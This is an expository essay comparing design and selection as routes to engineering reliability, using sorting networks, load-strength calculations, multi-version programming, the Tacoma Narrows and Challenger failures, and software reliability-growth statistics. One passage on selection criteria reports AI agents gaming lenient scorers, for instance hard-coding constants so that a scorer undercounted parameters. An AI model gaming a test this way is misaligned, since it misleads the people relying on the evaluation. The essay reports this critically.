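# Design and selection as routes to reliable engineered systems

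## Two ways to make something reliable

People can make a system reliable in two broad ways. They can predict how it would fail and choose a structure that avoids those failures, as bridge engineers mostly do. Or they can produce many variants, test each one and keep those that pass. Plant breeders have long worked this way, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by the same process without anybody intending it. Most engineering mixes the two, and people disagree about how much of each to use and when.

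Sorting a list of numbers is a small task that people have solved by both design and selection, and the results of each are on record. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Fewer steps are better. In 1964 the engineer Kenneth Batcher published a 63-step network for 16 numbers. His method was to sort the two halves, merge the odd-placed and even-placed numbers separately, then compare neighbours. The same method works for a million numbers. Anyone who follows the argument for the merging step knows that the network sorts correctly without having to run it.

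Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, bred his networks instead. He kept a population of 65,536 candidates, scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half and bred the next generation from the rest, with recombination and a few mutations. A long run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 330 million scorings. The best network had 65 steps, which was no better than the network produced by a general method that Bose and Nelson had published in 1962.

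Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored well when the network beside it failed them. A large group of networks with the same flaw could no longer remain stable, because tests for that flaw multiplied around it. This brought his best network down to 61 steps, but a human designer, Green, had already reached 60 in 1969. Hillis had also started the whole population with the 32 steps that open most of the best known networks, so more than half of the evolved network came from human design.

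### Between prediction and trial

Design means using a model that predicts how a system will behave to choose its structure before anyone builds or uses it. Selection means producing variants, testing them and keeping those that pass, whether or not anyone knows why they pass. Iterative design lies between the two. Engineers build something, watch it fail, work out the cause, change the design and repeat.

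Design and selection lie on a scale of how much the maker predicts before each trial and how much the maker learns from it. Batcher predicted everything and needed no trial. Hillis's program used no prediction of which mutations would help, and each trial gave it only a score. An engineer with a broken part is somewhere in the middle. She had reasons for the shape she chose, and if she finds the cause of the break, she can rule out a whole family of other shapes without building them.

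Predicting which changes are worth trying can greatly reduce the number of programs a search has to test. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a system called AlphaDev to write short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. They ran each routine on test sequences and rewarded AlphaDev for correct output and for routines that were short or fast. A neural network predicted which instruction was worth trying next. AlphaDev went through 12 million programs in the worst case, while a search by random mutation went through 31 trillion, over two million times as many. But a good starting point can replace good predictions, at least on the easy problems. When the random search started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the three fixed-length routines and used less computing, though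 it fell behind again on routines with branches.

Recent work still mixes design and selection. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) reports networks for 27 and 28 inputs that finish in 13 rounds of simultaneous comparisons, where the best earlier ones needed 14. A computer did the search, but people restricted it to networks with mirror symmetry. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) had a team of AI agents try to shorten a 180-step network for 31 inputs that descends from Batcher's merge, but they did not succeed. Their closest attempt had 179 steps and failed to sort one of the 28,024 patterns that remained after its fixed opening steps. This was a single run that took under three hours and cost $7.59, so it is weak evidence about what a longer search would find.

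### Nature, test bench, market, attacker

Variants do not select themselves, and it matters a good deal what does the selecting.

Natural selection keeps whatever leaves offspring, which is a narrower criterion than working well. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, point out that it favours neither an animal's comfort nor its survival after reproduction, and they think this helps explain why immune systems go wrong in old age. In bench testing, someone writes the criterion down. This makes the test easy to repeat, and failures are confined to the lab, but the test covers only the problems its builder thought of. A market selects products by what customers will pay for. Customers know things about their own needs that test engineers don't, but they can rarely tell how a product will behave in its tenth year.

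Unlike wind, an attacker looks for a system's weakest point and tries something new after it is repaired. The kinds of selector overlap, since a pathogen is a natural attacker and Hillis's parasites were attackers in a controlled experiment. Hillis explains that the parasites worked better than his random tests because, after the first few generations, nearly every viable network passed most of the random tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish good networks from slightly worse ones.

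### Being reliable and being known to be reliable

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time of the first failure, the reliability at time t is R(t) = P(T > t). The failure rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a system that has worked so far fails in the next moment. When that rate is a constant λ, R(t) = e^(−λt). A pump with a constant rate of one failure per 10,000 hours therefore has about a 90% chance of running 1,000 hours without failing. A failure mode is a particular way of failing, such as a leaking seal or a burned-out motor. Repairs remove failure modes, and the more often a mode occurred, the more its removal lowers the failure rate.

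The words "under stated conditions" matter because a system's reliability can depend on who supplies its inputs. The 179-step network with one bad pattern handles 99.996% of the patterns that remained after the opening steps, and someone who fed it random lists might be satisfied with it for a while. An attacker who knew the bad pattern could make the same network fail every time.

Making a system reliable is also different from knowing that it is reliable. Sorting networks are a fortunate case because a theorem shows that testing them on every list of zeros and ones is enough. Suppose a network puts a larger number x ahead of a smaller number y in its output. If we replace every number at least as large as x with a 1 and every smaller one with a 0, each comparison still goes the same way or becomes a tie, so a 1 comes out ahead of a 0. Any faulty network therefore fails on some list of zeros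 and ones. For 16 inputs there are 65,536 such lists, compared with about 21 trillion orderings of 16 different numbers. For 31 inputs there are about two billion lists, which the checking program in Ganesan's run tested in 8 to 15 seconds.

So a person can be certain that an evolved network works without understanding how. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, called Hillis's evolved sorter "inscrutable and mysterious" in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). Perhaps it is, but it can still be trusted, because somebody understood sorting networks in general well enough to check any particular one. Few systems come with such a theorem. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint argues that trust in a complicated artifact requires understanding its parts, and he uses a neural network trained to sort as his example.

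Even a proof holds only under its assumptions. Mankowitz and colleagues enumerated about 10^32 programs, with some pruning, and concluded that no routine for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) offered two counterexamples the following month. One contains a loop, and the search may have considered only programs that run straight through.

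### Efficient in what?

Which route is more efficient depends on whether we count trials, time, money or the harm that failures do along the way. Batcher's method is best on trials because it needs none. Hillis does well on elapsed time. His machine ran 100 to 1,000 generations a minute, so 5,000 generations took under an hour, while the human record took seven years to fall from 65 steps to 60. This comparison leaves out the price of a computer with 65,536 processors and the 32 borrowed steps. Harm was not a factor here, since the hundreds of millions of bad sorting networks hurt nobody.

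In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, draws a distinction that depends on the cost of evaluating an option. A selection process can try any option, get feedback and try again, and only the final choice counts, whereas a control process gets one path. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer on partial information and cannot go back to see how another course would have turned out. As the cost of evaluating an option rises towards infinity, selection turns into control, because the process can only pick one option and try to make it a good one.

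Demski's "selection" is broader than selection by physical trial because it includes search inside a model. *Control vs Selection*, a short post that builds on his, uses a house as an example. Someone who compares several blueprints and builds the best is selecting, and someone who starts building and alters the house as it goes up is controlling. Comparing blueprints is also design in the ordinary sense, because the rejected houses exist only on paper. Demski says at the end of his post that he is still somewhat confused about where the line between selection and control is. For reliability, the useful question is whether a failed trial only provides information or also causes a loss.

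### Whether engineers are selecting all along

Some writers deny that design is a separate route at all. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that when people try something beyond what they already know, they cannot know in advance that it will work, not that they choose at random. On this account, foresight comes from earlier trials, and thinking a problem through is an easier substitute for acting it out. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, applied the idea to his own field in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Calculations and wind-tunnel tests let engineers reject bad wings that would otherwise have failed in flight. Abbott makes a similar point in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, arguing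 that engineers seldom build systems that can evolve but do evolve their knowledge of how to build them.

Campbell's thesis is hard to refute, since any idea that somebody considers and drops can count as a variant. But it leaves the practical question unanswered. When a wing design fails in a calculation, the engineer loses an afternoon's work.

Friedrich Hayek argued for selection because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, much of it about local circumstances, and no planner could collect it. Competition is then a way to discover things nobody knew beforehand, including which product is good, and would be pointless if someone could name the winner in advance. Abbott argues similarly that a central authority over a large engineered system becomes a bottleneck and lacks the detailed information to decide well. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*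 counters that companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables for vehicle fleets and data centres. This is a fair objection to the claim that planning cannot scale, but it applies less to Hayek's main point, because a fleet planner already has the list of options, and Hayek was talking about options that nobody has listed yet.

Some researchers, including Schrom and colleagues, think foresight lets engineers outpace evolution. Natural selection moves in small steps, limited by mutation and recombination, and it favours answers to problems that organisms have already met. Engineers can change a whole system at once and prepare for an attack that has not happened. Schrom and colleagues qualify this with "in principle", because much real computer security is a series of patches with the same inherited burdens as a living body.

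Accounts of selection seem to disagree about whether it produces robust systems. Jurvetson says that it does, and that designed systems break easily. *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes, says nearly the opposite: selected things cope badly outside the conditions they were selected in, as human appetites do with unlimited ice cream. Both offer illustrations but no measurements. They may both be right if a selected system is robust to the conditions it was tested in and to little else.

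### What the choice seems to depend on

If neither design nor selection is always better, the choice between them should depend on conditions that people can check in each case. One condition is how accurate the model is. Batcher's model of a comparison was exact, because a comparison in a computer does what the mathematics describes. No model of a riveted joint is that accurate, and the less accurate a model is, the less useful its predictions are compared with a trial.

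The more harmful or expensive a failed trial is, the more a maker has to rely on design. A maker whose failed trials are harmless and cheap can run millions of them with little understanding of how the product works. But if each failure kills people or uses up a year's budget, the maker has to rule out most of the bad variants by analysis before building them.

Feedback has to arrive soon, and somebody has to be able to see it. Hillis got feedback in a fraction of a second. If a material cracks after thirty years, its builders have already retired. Some failures never show, and this is the core of John Wentworth's argument that iteration may not be enough for AI.

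The last condition is that the selection criterion (what the test actually measures) must match the aim. Ganesan's agents gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. One produced an adding machine with "one parameter" by writing the other numbers in as constants, which the scorer did not count. In the sorting run, the scoring scale was upside down, so the 180-step record scored 0.45 and a better 179-step network would have scored about 0.36. None of the automatic checks caught the error, but it did no damage because the agents never found a 179-step network that worked.

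## Predicting failures before anything is built

A bridge builder gets one bridge and has to look for its weaknesses while it is still a drawing, whereas Hillis could discard hundreds of millions of bad sorting networks. Engineers usually estimate the loads, list the ways the system could fail and model each one. Then they add safety margin and spare parts, and check how failures of single parts could combine to make the whole system fail.

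### Loads and failure modes

A load is anything that stresses a part, such as weight, heat, vibration or voltage. In the National Research Council's *System Design for Reliability* (2015), a panel that studied US defence equipment says engineers can estimate loads from the service records of similar systems, from field trials, or from sensors fitted to equipment in use. The panel thinks sensors are the most accurate, but a new kind of system has nothing in use to fit them to. Records from similar systems can mislead if those systems are used differently. For example, a washing machine in a commercial laundry runs more often than one in a home, and its many users treat it in more varied ways.

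Next, the engineers decide what each part must do and how poorly it can do it before it counts as having failed. *Failure of Engineering Artifacts* (Del Frate, 2012) starts from the standard definition of failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. By this definition, a pump that slowly loses pressure has failed once the pressure drops below the acceptable limit, even if it still pumps. The engineers then list the ways each part could fail, called failure modes, and record the possible causes of each, its effect on the rest of the system and how serious it would be. This procedure is called failure modes and effects analysis.

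Engineers also need to know the physical mechanism, because the calculation depends on it. A truck axle may snap when a wheel hits a deep pothole, or it may crack after ten years on ordinary roads. In the first case, a single load exceeds the axle's strength, so engineers only need to compare the load with the strength. In the second, no single load is too large, so they have to calculate how damage accumulates until the axle can no longer carry its usual load. Engineers check for some mechanisms because of past failures. Aircraft designers, for instance, learned a lot about metal fatigue from the wrecks of two Comet airliners that crashed in 1954.

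### Load against strength

For a single load there is a simple formula. Strength and load both vary, since beams from the same mill differ a little and so do the trucks that cross them. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution. Then strength minus load is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The part fails when strength minus load is below zero. The reliability index, β (beta), counts how many standard deviations the average difference is above zero:

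β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a part's strength has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, and its load has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6. Strength exceeds load by 40 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(64 + 36) = 10, so β, the ratio of the two, is 4. If the difference is normally distributed, the predicted chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000, the probability that a normal variable falls at least four standard deviations below its mean.

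Suppose the engineer underestimated the load and its true mean is 70. Then β is 3 and the part fails about 1.35 times in 1,000, about forty times as often as predicted. The table shows this error and three others that would be just as easy to make.

| What the engineer got wrong | β | Chance of failure | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Mean load is 70 instead of 60 | 3 | 1.35 in 1,000 | about 40 times |
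| Load has a standard deviation of 12 instead of 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 in 1,000 | about 90 times |
| Strength tends to be low when load is high (correlation −0.5) | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | about 16 times |
| Strength minus load is logistic instead of normal | 4 | 7 in 10,000 | about 22 times |

Load and strength can be correlated, as when heat raises the pressure in a pipe and also softens the metal. The last error, assuming the wrong distribution, is harder to find. A logistic curve looks much like a normal one in the middle but has thicker tails. An engineer would have to test several thousand parts to tell from the number of failures which curve was right, and that isn't feasible for most structures. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for forecasting how many parts will fail.

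Engineers usually protect against such errors with a safety margin. If the engineer raises the mean strength to 110 and the spread stays the same, β is 5 when the load estimate is right and still 4 when the true mean load is 70. The extra strength adds weight and expense, which is usually acceptable for a road bridge but often not for a rocket.

### From parts to the whole

Engineers use fault trees to work out how failures combine. They start from an event they want to prevent, such as the loss of cooling water in a plant, and work down through its causes. An "or" joins causes that are each enough alone, and an "and" joins causes that have to happen together.

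Engineers can calculate on paper how likely a design is to fail and which changes would help, before buying any parts. Suppose a water supply has two pumps, either of which is enough, but both run on the same power supply. Each pump fails with probability 1 in 100 and the power supply with probability 1 in 1,000. The water stops if both pumps fail (1 in 10,000) or the power fails, so the total probability is about 11 in 10,000. A third pump would barely help, because the power supply accounts for 10 of those 11. Giving each pump its own power supply would reduce the total to about 1.2 in 10,000.

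A traditional method in US defence work estimates the numbers at the bottom of the tree by taking an average failure rate for each type of part from a handbook and multiplying it by factors for quality and environment. The National Research Council panel calls the method's predictions highly misleading, because it uses failure counts without accounting for what caused the failures. The panel prefers physics-of-failure models, in which engineers use the loads, shape and material to calculate the stress at each point where a part could fail, and then how quickly that stress does damage.

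### Redundancy and independence

The pump calculation multiplied 1 in 100 by 1 in 100, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Most of the apparent benefit of redundancy comes from this multiplication. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each answer, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong. If each program is independently wrong with probability p, the system is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For programs that are each wrong once in a million runs, this is about 3 in a trillion per run. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

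Butler and Finelli find it reasonable to assume that copies of hardware wear out independently, provided the copies have separate boxes and power supplies and enough shielding from their surroundings. The assumption doesn't hold for design mistakes, because three copies of one program contain the same bugs and fail together. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. The proposers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

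Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a separate, well-tested program.

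Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180. Four others compared the cosines instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain the shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different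 people to make the same mistakes.

The programs were short, 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

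*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programs that write code. Forty-eight versions passed the acceptance test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions used the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Versions in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

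Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average version to 131 for the average group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall on 224 programming problems and twelve language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Votes among five versions achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

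All these experiments used programs that failed often enough for the failures to be counted. With better programs, the dependence would be harder to see. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low.

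Redundant hardware can share design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They note that hardware designers look for such common causes and change the design to remove them, rather than assuming that copies will fail independently. Software designers can sometimes use a mathematical proof of correctness instead.

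### Tacoma Narrows

A prediction can also fail because nobody considered the relevant failure mode. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940, and a wind of about 42 miles per hour brought it down that November.

The US government asked three engineers to investigate the collapse. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), describes the bridge as "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers of such bridges usually considered, including the steady push of the wind (reprinted in Structure magazine, 2022). The bridge failed because it oscillated. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state's transport department (WSDOT), lists the report's main points: the bridge was too flexible, its solid side girders and deck acted like an aerofoil, and engineers understood little about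 aerodynamic forces.

Engineers now usually describe the bridge's final motion as flutter. When the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the changed flow twisted it further. A steady wind is enough to keep this going. Popular accounts often explain the collapse by resonance instead, as if the wind had pushed in time with the bridge's natural swing. According to Structure magazine (2018), the wind at the site varied too much to push that regularly.

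The load-strength formula could not have predicted this, because it assumes that the load is independent of the structure, and at Tacoma the load depended on how the bridge moved. A stiffer deck would have helped much more than stronger steel. An earlier plan had open trusses 25 feet deep along the roadway, but the consulting engineer Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which were cheaper and strong enough against a steady wind. The trusses would have made the bridge much stiffer, so a better theory of static loads had allowed designers to remove a margin that also protected against something they were not calculating. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges before, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854, but designers' calculations no longer accounted for that danger.

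### The Space Shuttle

The failure of rubber O-rings in a booster rocket destroyed the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from leaking through the rocket's joints, and gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Engineers had listed this failure mode, but officials badly misjudged how likely it was.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the probability of two or more losses in 135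 flights is less than one in a million. At 1 in 100, it is about 39%. Two losses are too few to determine the true risk, since anything from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20 would fit them reasonably well, but they rule out the managers' estimate.

Feynman got close to the engineers' figure from past flights alone. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He guessed a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care.

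Feynman's account of the O-rings is mostly about a misuse of safety margins. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, but on one flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that has cracked a third of the way through. Bridge builders add margin for unexpected loads and flaws in the material, so if a beam cracks under its ordinary load, there is no margin.

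NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its formula came partly from fitting a line to data on a similar material. The data points differed from that line by up to a factor of two in either direction. Feynman objected less to the curve-fitting than to "believing the answer".

Margins on the main engines shrank in a similar way. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Officials later certified one set of turbine blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which the earliest cracks had appeared. Then they argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman accepted that this might be true, since cracks may grow slowly, but he did not think anyone knew it well enough.

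After Challenger, NASA relied much more on quantitative risk analysis, as Safie and Fuller describe. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the program. Her figure for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. Early forecasts ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, so by her estimate they were all too low. Hamlin's figure also comes from a model, but that model includes the accidents. She found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

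Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a careful analysis would have given at the time. They find a similar gap for nuclear reactors. A 1975 study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the world had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. The study left out the poor control-room instruments that made Three Mile Island worse, and risk analyses then did not cover operator actions like those at Chernobyl. That leaves Fukushima as the only known kind of accident, and one in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. The analysts seem to have judged the dangers they listed fairly well but missed others that made up more of the risk. This conclusion rests on three accidents, though, and counts Fukushima once although three reactors melted down there.

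### How much margins and physics can cover

Defenders of the design route can reply that engineers rarely trust a calculated probability on its own. Building codes require conservative assumptions about loads and materials. The European standard EN 1990 sets a target reliability index (β) of about 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary buildings, but its annex notes that this index may not match how often buildings actually fail, because that depends heavily on human error.

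Extra strength protects against many problems that nobody predicted. Heavier trucks, a poor weld and a patch of rust all use up the same margin in a beam, so the designer does not have to foresee which of them will occur. Extra strength does not help when an unforeseen failure has a different mechanism, as it did at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin to the calculated probability of failure. For a new system without much new technology or time pressure, they would add an allowance for unknown risks about equal to the calculated risk. For a system developed under conditions like the Shuttle's, with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who weigh cost as heavily as safety, the allowance is four times the calculated risk, so a predicted 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. In extreme cases, it is up to nine times. They took these multipliers from a few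 programmes, mostly for rockets, and it is hard to know how well the numbers apply to other systems. But the method at least requires the analyst to estimate the risk that the analysis left out.

Engineers can also use physical models on designs with no history. Someone who relies on failure records has to rate every new material lower, because it has no records. The National Research Council panel says that physics-of-failure models work as well for new materials and structures as for old ones. This is true for mechanisms that engineers already understand, but it seems too generous as a general claim. The static theory used at Tacoma was sound physics, but it did not account for how the bridge would move in the wind.

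Such models are often trustworthy because of many small trials. Feynman writes that manufacturers usually develop aircraft engines by testing the materials, then single parts such as bearings, and only then building the whole engine, so that they find most faults while they are still cheap to fix. NASA's contractors designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When its turbine blades cracked, the engineers could not easily tell whether the cause was the material, the heat or the vibration, and finding out on a complete engine was extremely expensive. They had aimed for an engine that would last 55 missions, but had to replace its high-pressure oxygen pump after every five or six missions' worth of running.

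The National Research Council panel similarly complains that defence contractors leave too many faults to be found by testing late in development. Early tests of parts and models can reveal faults sooner. Since the Tacoma Narrows collapse, designers of long suspension bridges have tested scale models of their decks in wind tunnels before construction, when they can still change the design if a model flutters.

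## Testing and repairing until failures stop

Software engineers and the makers of many weapons and machines often run the complete system until it fails, repair it and run it again, so they find faults later than bridge designers do. If the repairs work, the system fails less and less often, which engineers call reliability growth. This improvement comes from iterative design rather than pure selection.

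### Run, fail, repair

The US Department of Defense calls the procedure "test, analyze, and fix". According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), engineers test the system again after each repair to see whether the failure is gone and whether the repair has caused a new one.

In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a regularity in such tests of aircraft accessories. When he plotted total failures against total testing time, both on logarithmic scales, the points lay roughly on a straight line. If N(T) is the number of failures by time T, the line corresponds to

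N(T) = μT^β

where μ sets the scale and β the rate of improvement. The failure rate at time T is the slope of this curve, μβT^(β−1). If β is 1, the repairs achieve nothing and failures keep arriving at the same rate. If β is below 1, the gaps between failures grow in proportion to T^(1−β).

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures from the debugging of a command-and-control system. After every ten failures, Littlewood used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next one.

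| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 842 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

The mean time to failure rose by about 200 seconds between the 40th and 80th failures, which took 14,000 seconds of testing. A similar rise between the 110th and 130th failures took 25,000 seconds. Over the whole table, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This fits Duane's line with β a little under 0.5, so doubling the mean time to failure takes nearly four times as much testing in total.

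After 21 hours of testing, the system still failed about every 18 minutes. If the trend continued, the testers would need about two years of continuous testing to reach ten hours between failures, and several hundred thousand years to reach one year between failures.

This is one program and one model, but Littlewood says that every data set his research centre had analysed showed diminishing returns. He also describes a system in everyday use whose failure rate fell to about one per 100 hours as engineers changed its hardware and software after failures. Aircraft flight-control systems must meet a target of one failure per billion hours.

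The National Research Council panel does not support using growth models to forecast reliability unless somebody has validated them thoroughly, and it expects that validation would usually show the forecasts failing beyond the very near future. One reason is that test conditions change. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, its reliability may seem to fall even though they have removed several faults.

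### Why the returns shrink

Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers repair them first and gain a lot from each repair. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing one makes less difference.

In 1984, E. N. Adams of IBM published data showing how much software faults can differ in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces his estimates for nine products. In each product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, while a fault in the most frequent class would cause one about every 19 months. In the first product listed, fewer than 2% of the faults accounted for about two-thirds of the expected failures, and the rarest third for less than 1%. A test laboratory has almost no chance of finding any particular one of these rarest faults. But if 5,000 customers run the same product, one of them will encounter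 it about once a year.

If every repair works, the expected failure rate after testing has a simple upper limit. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it is still hidden after testing for a time t is e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. The maximum of this contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and it occurs when λ = 1/t. After 1,000 hours of testing, the faults that matter most are therefore those that appear about once in 1,000 hours. Testers have probably found the more frequent ones, and the rarer ones seldom cause failures. A program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), so halving this limit takes twice as much testing.

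The same formula gives a rough minimum for the number of faults left in Littlewood's system. When testing ended, the total test time was about 70 times the mean time to failure, so the program must have started with at least 70 × 2.718, or about 190, faults. If each of the 130 failures led to the repair of a different fault, at least 60 faults remained.

Repairs do not always work, though, and some introduce new faults. Littlewood says that most growth models ignore this, and he considers it their most serious weakness for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage one bad repair can do. For the first product in Adams's data, an average fault caused about 50 times as many failures as one of the rarest faults. If more than one repair in 50 introduced an average fault, repairing the rarest faults would make the product less reliable.

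### What a run without failures proves

Because the last repair may have been faulty, Littlewood describes a cautious policy of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the time it has run without failing since the repair. Testers then need to know how much evidence of reliability that failure-free time provides.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

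(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher p would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. This is called the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

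A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts who assessed the evidence would accept a claim of only one in 1,000, and a second look at the rest of the plant showed that this was enough. After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed to support the original requirement at 99% confidence.

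Engineers can also use a failure-free record to estimate how long a system will keep running. Suppose that before the test an engineer considers all constant failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a year without failing thus has an even chance of getting through a second year.

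These calculations assume that future use will be like the test. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If a customer's new equipment occasionally sends that combination, the customer could see regular failures despite the supplier's long, clean operating record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

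For the most demanding requirements, even a perfect test would take too long. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, those copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

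Reliability growth models do not remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied one to failure data from six programs. In one program, each repair cut the failure probability by about three quarters on average. At that pace the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

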